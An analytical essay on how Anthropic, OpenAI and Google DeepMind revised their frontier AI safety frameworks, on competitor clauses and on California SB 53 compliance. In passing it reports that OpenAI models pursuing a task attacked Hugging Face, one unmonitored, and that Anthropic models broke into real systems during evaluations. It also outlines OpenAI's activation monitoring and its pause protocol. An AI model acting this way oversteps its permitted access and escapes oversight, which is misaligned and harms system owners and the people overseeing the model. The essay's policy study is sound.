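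Anthropic's published arguments are substantive but not conclusive. An insider who copied the weights and posted them online would also give large numbers of people an unfiltered model, and Anthropic could not patch the leak as it could a jailbreak. The small number of employees capable of this matters less if one is enough. The changelog does not show whether Anthropic could have met the old standard by 22 May, so it is unclear whether the footnote made the release possible or only brought the text into line with the threats Anthropic had in mind.

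Anthropic had loosened its testing rules earlier, in version 2.0 of its policy, dated 15 October 2024. The first version required comprehensive evaluations every three months, with a safety margin large enough that a model would not cross a threshold before the next tests even if its effective computing power grew sixfold. It also specified how much computing power testers should use to draw out a model's full abilities. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months and replaced the figures for the margin and the testers' computing power with general requirements. Anthropic said that the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise margin.

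At the same time, Anthropic disclosed that it had broken some of the old rules. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and in one domain it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin. It then relaxed both rules. This may well have been sensible, since companies often discover that a rule is badly designed by trying to follow it, but the record would look the same if the company had found a good rule inconvenient. Under a statute like California's, the state could still have sought a penalty for the late tests, but the same delay after the revision would have been lawful.

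Version 2.0 narrowed two other protections:

- **Autonomous replication.** A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help had previously triggered the ASL-3 safeguards. Reaching that level now led only to further evaluation and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer believed that the capability, at the level it had first chosen, called for ASL-3.
- **Copying by distillation.** Anthropic dropped a promise to protect its less capable models from distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on another model's outputs. It reasoned that these models had not reached potentially harmful capabilities.

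On 31 March 2025, in version 2.1, Anthropic also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it developed models at the level below. Under that promise, it would have had to define the ASL-4 tests by the time it developed its first ASL-3 model, which it released less than two months later. Anthropic considered the scheme needlessly complex because dangerous capabilities do not emerge in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In the same revision, it did some of the forward planning that the old promise had called for by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

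### Risks that developers stopped tracking

OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion as one of its main categories of risk. A model would have reached the critical level if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April, removed persuasion from the framework. The company would instead address it through its Model Spec (its guidelines for how models should behave), a restriction on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

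In the rewrite, OpenAI introduced five criteria for the risks it tracks. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing dangers, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It kept biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as tracked categories. It put nuclear and radiological risks, long-range autonomy and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests) into a new class of research categories. OpenAI studies these, but they have no thresholds that block a release.

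The next day, *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported the removal of persuasion as the main news. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, rejected OpenAI's reasoning for the removal. Mowshowitz accepted that society must deal with many everyday forms of persuasion, but argued that no social response could cope with a model at the old critical level for persuasion. He added that a company needs to track and measure a danger long before it becomes a problem.

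His objection is strongest for the extreme case. OpenAI's usage rules can prohibit a political campaign from using its model, but unlike the old framework, they do not require the company to find out whether a new model is far more persuasive than the last. A persuasion category has since returned in the compliance framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May 2026, which covers "harmful manipulation", one of the European Code's four compulsory risks. Unlike OpenAI, which had removed persuasion from its earlier framework, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

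Anthropic also removed risks from its policy, with less explanation. Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 dropped radiological and nuclear risks and all references to cyber operations, which the old policy had listed as a capability under active assessment. They found no explanation in the new policy and guessed that Anthropic no longer thought these risks likely to cause a catastrophe. Version 3.0 also added a category for sabotage by models with extensive access to sensitive systems, for example a model that interferes with the training of its successor.

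By August 2026, Anthropic had discovered that its own models had broken into real-world systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). These breaches were not catastrophes, and Anthropic may still be right that cyberattacks fall below the level its policy addresses. But Anthropic has not published its reason, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the breaches undermine its decision.

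### OpenAI's new levels and reports

OpenAI also cut its four risk levels to two in April 2025. The second version of its framework drops Low and Medium. It keeps High, for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for capabilities that could open unprecedented routes to it. OpenAI may release a model at the High level once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the Critical level also needs such safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

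The public lost information more than protection when OpenAI removed the low and medium grades, because those grades had never blocked a release. A move from low to medium had shown outsiders that a danger was growing before OpenAI had to act on it. OpenAI supplemented its reports on a model's capabilities with Safeguards Reports, which describe the model's protections and how the company tested them. It also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

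*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the new text, praises its clearer account of how tests and safeguards fit together and its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the commentary concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not specify how sure it must be that a safeguard works. This criticism is fair, since the phrase "sufficiently minimize" lets the people who want to release the model decide how much confidence is required.

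OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models on 16 April, the day after it published the new framework, and assessed them under it. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the rewrite followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. OpenAI had not drafted the revision in a hurry. In a 7 February update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said it was already working on a revised version with new risk thresholds. The timing still looks suspicious, and OpenAI could have planned the rewrite for good reasons but chosen a convenient date to publish it.

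### Smaller changes after version 3.0

Anthropic revised its policy three times in the 29 months between the first version and version 3.0. It then made four more revisions in under five months, and these went in different directions.

Anthropic presented version 3.1, dated 2 April 2026, mainly as a clarification. The company restated the threshold for automated AI research after readers pointed out ambiguous wording. It also stated explicitly that it could still pause development when the policy did not require it. This answered some of the criticism of version 3.0 but did not restore a duty to pause.

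Version 3.2, of 29 April, gave new powers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold Anthropic to its public mission. The trust may now request an external review of a Risk Report. Anthropic must get the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers and brief the trust regularly. This partly addressed the GovAI researchers' complaint about self-reporting, because a body other than the company's management can now start a review.

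On 26 May, in version 3.3, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under the July text, a model reaches the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists. The resulting weapon must be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic said the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". A reader cannot tell from this explanation whether the threshold became easier or harder to reach, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

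Version 3.4, of 8 July, tightened one rule on disclosure and relaxed two others. Anthropic must now disclose in general terms when it redacts the public version of a Risk Report, as it was already doing. It no longer has to show the complete report to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees must receive it, and the rest see a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information as reasons for this change. A report may also now describe the company's position as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so that its writers need not add late developments at short notice. Anthropic also adjusted its threshold for automated research again.

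Anthropic's amendment procedure is stricter than California's in one respect. Anthropic promises in its voluntary policy to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, while California lets a company work from an unpublished version for up to 30 days. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. A board that agrees with management can still approve the removal of a central commitment, as happened with version 3.0.

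### OpenAI's tightening after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models trying to complete a task attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced stricter safeguards and promised to "evolve" the company's Preparedness Framework to bring them together.

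OpenAI introduced most of the safeguards before the promised rewrite. It had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run remained on hold. It required stronger isolation for any program that runs code written by a model, and cut risky work off from the internet. Automatic detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

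OpenAI's old monitoring had not covered every training run or every use of a model with tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports OpenAI's admission that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the model use being monitored. OpenAI has tightened its safeguards in substance, since it accepted this extra computing load and delayed research to make the change.

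OpenAI has changed its safety practices, but as of the start of December it does not appear to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* designated Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical cybersecurity level, still applying the April 2025 framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes further practices. A model must now pass one safety review to move from research to internal use and another before external release. Frontier training takes place without live internet access, and OpenAI has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

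Under a law that requires a company to comply with its own framework, a safeguard announced in a blog post becomes a legal duty only if the company also writes it into the framework it has designated under that law. Until then, the company can drop the safeguard without amending the framework. OpenAI may have good reasons to test new controls before committing to them, but as a result its practice became stricter in August without a change to its written commitments.

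Staff changes can also affect a framework whose text stays the same. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains. If the report were right, OpenAI would have weakened its ability to carry out the framework at about the time it promised to strengthen it, and no rule on amendments would have required it to tell anyone.

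### Timing and tracking

Several revisions came within days of a model release. Anthropic published version 2.0 of its framework a week before an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and version 2.2 eight days before Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI published its second framework a day before o3. The timing alone proves little, because these companies release models so often that almost any date is close to a release. A revision is more telling if it relaxed a requirement that would have applied to the model about to be released. Anthropic made such a change in version 2.2, narrowing the ASL-3 security standard just before it first had to meet it.

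OpenAI's removal of persuasion also fits the pattern, because the company no longer had to grade o3 in that category. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy differs in that the company said it wanted to restructure its commitments before it reached the higher levels. Two weeks earlier, however, it had reported that a threshold for automated research was becoming harder to rule out. Version 3.0 replaced that threshold and dropped the "affirmative case" that crossing it would have required.

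Automated tracking of web pages is a poor substitute for this kind of comparison. ConductAtlas (2026) stores dated copies of company pages, counts the sentences that change and rates the severity of each change. In August 2026 it recorded an update to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, but OpenAI had only replaced a featured article on the page that presents the document. The tracker compared eight sentences, far fewer than the framework contains. Counting edited sentences would be misleading even if the count covered the full text. Anthropic, for example, removed a class of attackers from its security standard by changing a single footnote.

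The table below sorts Anthropic's and OpenAI's revisions by their effect on the companies' commitments. "Both" marks a revision that strengthened some commitments and weakened others.

| Date | Revision | Weaker | Stronger | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | Evaluations every six months instead of three; fixed safety margin dropped; replication no longer triggers ASL-3 | New reports on capabilities and safeguards; new threshold for AI research | Both |
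| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.1 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Both |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI, second framework | Persuasion removed; Low and Medium levels removed; requirements adjustable if a competitor takes more risk | Safeguards Reports; new research categories | Both |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | More insiders excluded from the ASL-3 security standard | None | Weaker |
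| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Pause commitment removed; Security Level 4 becomes a recommendation; nuclear, radiological and cyber risks dropped | Risk Reports; Frontier Safety Roadmap; sabotage category | Both |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.1 | None evident | None; freedom to pause made explicit | Mainly clarification |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.2 | None evident | Trust can request external review and must approve reviewers | Stronger |
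| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.3 | Weapons threshold revised, effect unclear | Weapons threshold revised, effect unclear | Unclear |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Fewer employees must receive the complete Risk Report; reports may be up to 30 days out of date | Redactions must be disclosed | Both |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI, announced rewrite | None announced | Stricter isolation, monitoring and alignment checks | Stronger in practice; framework text apparently unchanged by December |

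## Clauses that allow weaker safeguards when a competitor takes more risk

Anthropic and OpenAI made most of the changes described so far by rewriting their frameworks. A developer can also lower its safeguards without rewriting its framework if the framework contains a competitor clause, which allows weaker safeguards when another developer releases a riskier system. OpenAI adopted the most detailed of these clauses in April 2025. Anthropic had a shorter one until February 2026, when it replaced the clause with commitments that depend on competitors in a different way. Google DeepMind once made its whole framework conditional on what the rest of the industry did, but has since dropped that wording.

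### OpenAI's four conditions

Under Section 4.3 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in an area of capability if a rival develops or releases a model at the High or Critical level in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a model could greatly increase the risk of severe harm, so its own safeguards would achieve less. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. To lower its safeguards, OpenAI must also meet four conditions.

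OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has done this. It makes that judgement itself, and it has not specified what evidence would be enough. If the rival has released its model, OpenAI can test what the model does and how easily users get around its filters. It will know much less about how the rival protects its model weights or monitors models that only the rival's staff use. When OpenAI announced the framework, it mentioned only rivals that release a high-risk system. The framework also covers rivals that develop one without releasing it, and OpenAI might then have little evidence beyond rumours.

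OpenAI must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Outsiders can check this condition more easily than the others, but OpenAI set no deadline for the acknowledgement and did not promise to name the rival, publish its evidence or describe the safeguards that remain. A sentence in the documents accompanying a new model might be enough to meet the condition.

Next, OpenAI must assess that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It has not put a number on "meaningfully", and there is no outside standard it could use. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, noted in its comparison of company frameworks that there is no agreement on how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI would therefore choose its own standard when a lenient one would help it most. The condition also gets easier to meet as the rival becomes more reckless. If the rival's model has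 already made a catastrophe much more likely, the risk OpenAI adds will look small as a share of the total.

Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's and share information to support that claim. It included this condition explicitly to avoid a race to the bottom. However, slightly more protective safeguards would be enough, and it is not always clear whose safeguards are more protective. If the rival guards its weights well but has poor filters against misuse, OpenAI could weaken its own security, keep slightly better filters and argue that its safeguards were more protective overall. OpenAI also did not specify whether it would share the information with the public, a regulator or somebody else.

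OpenAI's leadership makes this decision, like its other decisions about safeguards, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group and under the oversight of a board committee. Nobody outside the company has to agree that any of the four conditions is met.

The framework also gives OpenAI a less visible way to take competitors into account. Under section 4.2, whenever the advisory group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold and any public evidence of how those companies protect them. The four conditions do not apply to this step. If a rival's poorly protected model is already on the market, the group could conclude that modest safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk from OpenAI's model, and OpenAI would not have to acknowledge anything. OpenAI could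 reply that section 4.2 must have a narrower meaning, because otherwise section 4.3 would be pointless. That is a sensible interpretation, but the framework does not explain how the two sections differ.

The clause appears to be still in force, since OpenAI does not seem to have published the rewrite it promised in August 2026.

### Anthropic's old footnote and its replacement

A footnote in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures, and that developer's actions posed "a serious risk for the world". Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. If it lowered them, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the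 US government to regulate.

OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's because OpenAI promised to confirm the facts rigorously and to stay safer than the rival. Anthropic promised neither, so it could in principle have become less safe than the developer it was citing. Anthropic did, however, promise to seek regulation, which OpenAI did not. METR had recommended an exception of this kind in 2023, when it first proposed such policies. In METR's version, a developer would use the exception only after exhausting other ways to prevent the danger, including intensive lobbying. It would then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

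Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no such footnote. Instead, an appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations, two of which can require it to delay a model. Both concern "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
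- **Competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk. It will delay its models until it can.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but it will not necessarily delay anything.

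Neither of the duties to delay would apply in a close race with one careless competitor, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and not all of its competitors would be careful. People who worry about a race between AI companies usually have this situation in mind.

Anthropic also changed what happens when it does not know what its competitors are doing. Under the old footnote, its safeguards stayed in place unless it found that a rival was acting dangerously. Under version 3.0, the duty to delay begins only when Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, so without that evidence it is free to proceed. Anthropic writes that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to determine which situation applies.

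Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy improved the procedure for citing competitors as a reason to go ahead. The procedure applies when Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small. Its Risk Report must then compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it themselves. The trust's approval is a real check because its members do not run the company. OpenAI's framework requires no comparable approval.

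Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) keeps the appendix and this procedure but changes the definition of a highly capable model. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automated research has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic can therefore edit this definition to change when its commitments about competitors start to apply, without changing the commitments themselves.

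### Conditions at Google DeepMind and Meta

In early 2025, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations in the field adopted similar ones. This was looser than either of the clauses above, because DeepMind could have held back its protocols if other organisations did nothing, even if no rival had acted dangerously.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, rewords the same passage to say that adopting the measures would reduce risk for society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". Version 3.1 keeps this sentence. The new wording describes how well the measures would work and no longer reserves a right to abandon them. Google DeepMind could still use the same reasoning to justify a weaker framework later, but this passage would not excuse it from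 following the current one.

Competitors can also affect a framework through the baseline it uses to measure danger. Meta's February 2025 framework judged a model partly by comparing it with existing tools, and OpenAI credits that framework with informing its own criteria for choosing which risks to track. Under one of OpenAI's criteria, a risk counts only if people could not already cause the same harm with existing tools. If "existing tools" includes other companies' latest AI models, each risky release makes the next model look less dangerous, which raises the threshold even if no clause provides for it and no one decides to change it or amends the framework.

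A developer can keep rivals' new models from shifting its baseline for comparison by fixing the baseline's date. OpenAI's criterion excludes frontier AI from the comparison, and OpenAI gives tools available in 2021 as an example of a baseline. In its July 2026 threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with the best AI models of 2023.

### Whether using a clause counts as amending the framework

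OpenAI and Anthropic wrote these clauses into voluntary policies, and both use separate documents to comply with California's SB 53. The legal problem arises if a developer includes or refers to such a clause in the framework it designates under the act.

Suppose a designated framework requires an outside laboratory to test a model's misuse filters before release, unless a competitor has already released a similar model without such a test. If a competitor does so, the developer can skip the test and still comply with its framework, without changing the document. If the developer deleted the testing requirement instead, it would have to publish a justification within 30 days, although the public would face the same untested filters in both cases.

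The wording of SB 53 supports the developer. A developer must justify a material modification when it "makes" one, and must publish "the modified" framework. In this example, the developer has no modified framework to publish. The Attorney General could answer that the act aims at transparency and that readers would want to know about the change, but a court would have to stretch the word "modification" to cover a company that did exactly what its published text allowed.

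OpenAI would find it harder to argue that using its clause leaves its framework unmodified, because the clause does not specify which safeguards would remain. OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", so somebody at the company would have to choose a new level and tell the staff to apply it. If a framework consists of a company's documented protocols, as OpenAI describes its designated framework, new written instructions that replace the old requirements look very much like a modified framework. In its announcement, OpenAI summarised the clause by writing that it "may adjust our requirements", and the justification rule is meant to cover changes in what a framework requires.

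The placement of Anthropic's old footnote also suggests that the company would have treated lower safeguards as an amendment. Anthropic attached the footnote to the paragraph on changes to the policy, which required board approval and publication before a change took effect. By contrast, the duty in version 3.0 to delay a model while Anthropic is ahead ends when the company stops believing that it has a significant lead. If a designated framework contained a duty like that, the duty could end without anyone editing the framework or even writing anything down.

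A developer has the best argument for avoiding the justification rule when its clause fixes in advance both the trigger and the resulting safeguards. The argument is weaker when the clause lets the developer choose new safeguards later. Because the rule applies only to modifications, developers never have to justify exceptions in the first version of a framework, which gives them a reason to make those exceptions broad.

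Other parts of the act would still apply. If a developer copied OpenAI's four conditions into its designated framework, it would have to comply with them, and the state could seek a penalty if it lowered a safeguard without acknowledging this publicly. But the acknowledgement would have no 30-day deadline and would not have to include reasons. The transparency report for the developer's next new model would also have to describe how it had fulfilled its framework, which might reveal that it had used the exception. If it weakened the safeguards on a model already in use, it might not have to publish a new report. The ban on misleading statements would at least prohibit it from claiming that the old safeguards were still in place.

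### The argument from marginal risk

The argument for competitor clauses is based on marginal risk, which is how much one developer's choice changes the total risk, given what everyone else is doing. Suppose a rival offers a model that will help anyone make a known biological weapon. A would-be attacker whom OpenAI's filters block can use the rival's model instead, so the filters prevent few attacks. They still slow OpenAI's products down and block some legitimate biologists.

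Strict safeguards may also reduce a careful company's influence. If it stops work while others continue, it may lose customers, researchers and its place in discussions with governments. Anthropic relied on this argument when it dropped its pause commitment. A pause might not serve as a warning either, because competitors could treat it as an opportunity and officials might find the evidence of danger unconvincing. On this view, a clause with published conditions is better than an absolute promise that the company will break under pressure.

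This argument works best for misuse, where one dangerous model can substitute for another. Even there it has limits, since the careful company's model may be more capable or easier to use than the rival's, and the rival may later repair its filters or withdraw its model. The argument works much less well when each developer is a separate source of danger. A rival's model might sabotage safety research or escape its developer's control, but that does not make the same failure at the careful company less likely or less harmful, so the two risks add up. OpenAI's clause covers every category its framework tracks, including AI self-improvement, and does not distinguish between these situations.

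An example with invented numbers shows how the risks can accumulate. Developers A, B and C have safeguards at levels 8, 7 and 5 on a ten-point scale. A developer at level 10 has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and each level below that adds 0.1 percentage points. Each developer's framework allows it to lower its safeguards to just above the level of its least careful competitor, here by a tenth of a level, provided that this does not raise the total risk "meaningfully". All three interpret this condition as allowing an increase of less than 0.3 percentage points. Later, a fourth developer, D, enters the market at level 3.

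| Stage | A | B | C | D | Combined yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 7 | 5 | – | 2.50% |
| A and B fall to just above C | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5 | – | 2.98% |
| D enters | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5 | 3 | 4.18% |
| A, B and C fall to just above D | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3 | 4.77% |

A's first step adds 0.29 points and B's adds 0.19. After D arrives, A and B each add another 0.20 points and C adds 0.19. All five steps pass the test, and after each one the developer is still safer than the competitor it cites. Together they add 1.07 points. If A, B and C had kept their original safeguards, the combined risk after D's arrival would have been 3.70%, so the clauses raised it by more than a quarter. (The table simply adds the developers' risks together, which is close enough when the chances are this small.)

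The result depends on the assumption that each developer is a separate source of danger. If the only threat were an attacker looking for the least protected model, most of the risk would depend on C's safeguards at the start and D's later, and the other companies' adjustments would matter much less.

In this example, OpenAI's fourth condition requires each developer to stay above the one it cites, so the levels converge on the lowest but do not fall below it. Without that condition, as under Anthropic's old footnote, B could have dropped to level 4 when it cited C, and A and C could then have cited B. OpenAI's condition might also raise safeguards again if D improved, because OpenAI must "keep" its own more protective than D's. But the clause does not require OpenAI to return to its original level if D leaves the market.

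### Objections to the clauses and their use so far

Critics attacked OpenAI's clause as soon as it appeared. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, also saw a race to the bottom, and took the clause as a sign that none of the company's safety commitments were fixed and that competitive pressure governed its decisions.

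Neither critic, as Goldman and Kahn quote them, discusses the four conditions, and the condition that OpenAI must stay more protective than its rival partly answers both. But part of their objection still holds, because OpenAI's minimum safeguards depend on the behaviour of its least careful competitor, which gives that competitor some control over how safe everyone else has to be. The clause also weakens the pressure on a careless developer to improve. When its rivals lower their standards towards its own, the gap that customers and regulators can see shrinks, and its conduct starts to look normal.

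A commitment that depends on competitors can also call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic promises to match its competitors if all of them can show that they have contained catastrophic risk. This gives a careful rival some assurance that Anthropic will not undercut it, and Anthropic hopes such commitments can help prevent an accidental race to the bottom. But if even one competitor fails to meet the condition, Anthropic does not have to match any of them.

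No developer appears to have announced that it has used a competitor clause to lower its safeguards. In July 2026, Anthropic still said that a situation in which a careful developer pauses while others press ahead "has not yet arisen". OpenAI tightened its safeguards that summer after its own models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI would have to acknowledge publicly that it had used section 4.3, so its silence is some evidence that it has not. Its silence is much weaker evidence about section 4.2, under which it can weigh its competitors' risks without telling anyone.

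## Separate documents for legal compliance and voluntary policy

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a compliance framework, which the company designates as its framework under SB 53, and a separate voluntary safety policy. They can change the voluntary policy without following the act's rules on amendments. Almost all the revisions and competitor clauses discussed so far are in the voluntary policies.

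### How developers came to keep two documents

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and other companies already followed, and gave its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. On 19 December, two weeks before the act took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. No other major AI company had yet detailed its plans for complying, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said the new document would serve SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect what the company considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it.

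In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) encouraged California to treat developers as compliant if they signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's Code of Practice, or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. California's SB 53 does not offer that option for the framework duty. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which is both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the fuller framework it keeps for the EU. OpenAI also kept its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. It describes the newer document as an application of relevant parts of the older one to specific legal duties.

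Companies have legitimate reasons to keep two documents, because the statutory definitions differ from their own. SB 53 covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harm to thousands. A cyberattack on hospitals that killed 200 people would meet the act's threshold but not OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. Anthropic reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the most extreme dangers, such as threats to human existence. A footnote in version 3.0 of its policy leaves the statutory definitions to "separate compliance frameworks". Anthropic also wanted to keep the policy focused on its most important measures instead of adding every legal obligation.

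### OpenAI's two frameworks compared

OpenAI copied most of its thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons from one document to the other, but not the safeguards attached to those thresholds.

| Point of comparison | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (compliance) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks with defined levels | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control |
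| Risks without defined levels | Research categories, such as long-range autonomy and sandbagging | Harmful manipulation |
| Thresholds | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3; for cyber and biological risks, tiers 2 and 3 closely follow High and Critical |
| Consequence of reaching High or tier 2 | Named standards for security and, depending on the risk, for misuse and misalignment | "Appropriate" measures, tailored to the model |
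| Consequence of reaching Critical or tier 3 | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No separate consequence |
| Condition for not deploying | No release at High until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | No deployment if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, unless further measures sufficiently minimise it |
| Competitors | OpenAI may lower its safeguards on four conditions | No such clause |

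The most important commitment found only in the voluntary document is to halt development. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The compliance framework has no equivalent. In it, OpenAI writes that it may approve a model for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable. A regulator could argue that this condition prohibits further development when the risk is unacceptable, but OpenAI's explicit promise covers only deployment.

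If OpenAI deleted the duty to halt from its Preparedness Framework, it would not have to change its compliance framework or publish a justification under SB 53. It could then keep developing a model at the Critical level without violating either document.

This division already matters in disputes about OpenAI's conduct. After the Hugging Face attack in July, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Fortune (2026) that the model involved appeared to meet the Critical criteria for cybersecurity. He asked whether OpenAI planned to have Critical-level safeguards before going further. His question was a serious one under the Preparedness Framework, but the text OpenAI had designated under SB 53 did not require it to stop.

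OpenAI's compliance framework is stricter or broader than its Preparedness Framework in a few places. It includes manipulation, which OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, and has three tiers for loss of control. It also has no competitor clause. If OpenAI lowered a safeguard because a rival had done so, it would still have to keep the remaining risk within acceptable levels. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and could take its rivals' conduct into account.

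### Anthropic's two documents and the February 2026 revision

Anthropic's two documents also cover different risks. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The framework sorts models into capability tiers for these risks and explains how the company mitigates them, protects model weights and handles safety incidents. The thresholds in version 3.0 of the voluntary policy cover only chemical and biological weapons, sabotage and automated research.

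The voluntary policy gives more detail about what Anthropic plans to do at each threshold. For automated research, for example, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees or models. Anthropic's announcement of the compliance framework mentions a tiered system but does not describe the safeguards for each tier or any condition for withholding a model.

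In February 2026, two months after its compliance framework came out, Anthropic introduced Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap in its voluntary policy. The policy also keeps older promises to commission an outside review about once a year of whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns. SB 53 does not require Anthropic to copy any of these commitments into the compliance framework, which is the document that binds it.

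It is unclear whether Anthropic also changed its compliance framework when it dropped its pause commitment on 24 February. There are three possibilities:

- **The compliance framework never contained the commitment.** SB 53 then did nothing to protect it, and Anthropic could drop it without giving the state or the public a statutory justification.
- **Anthropic removed it from both documents.** That would almost certainly have been a material modification, and if it took effect on 24 February, Anthropic had until 26 March to publish the new text and a justification.
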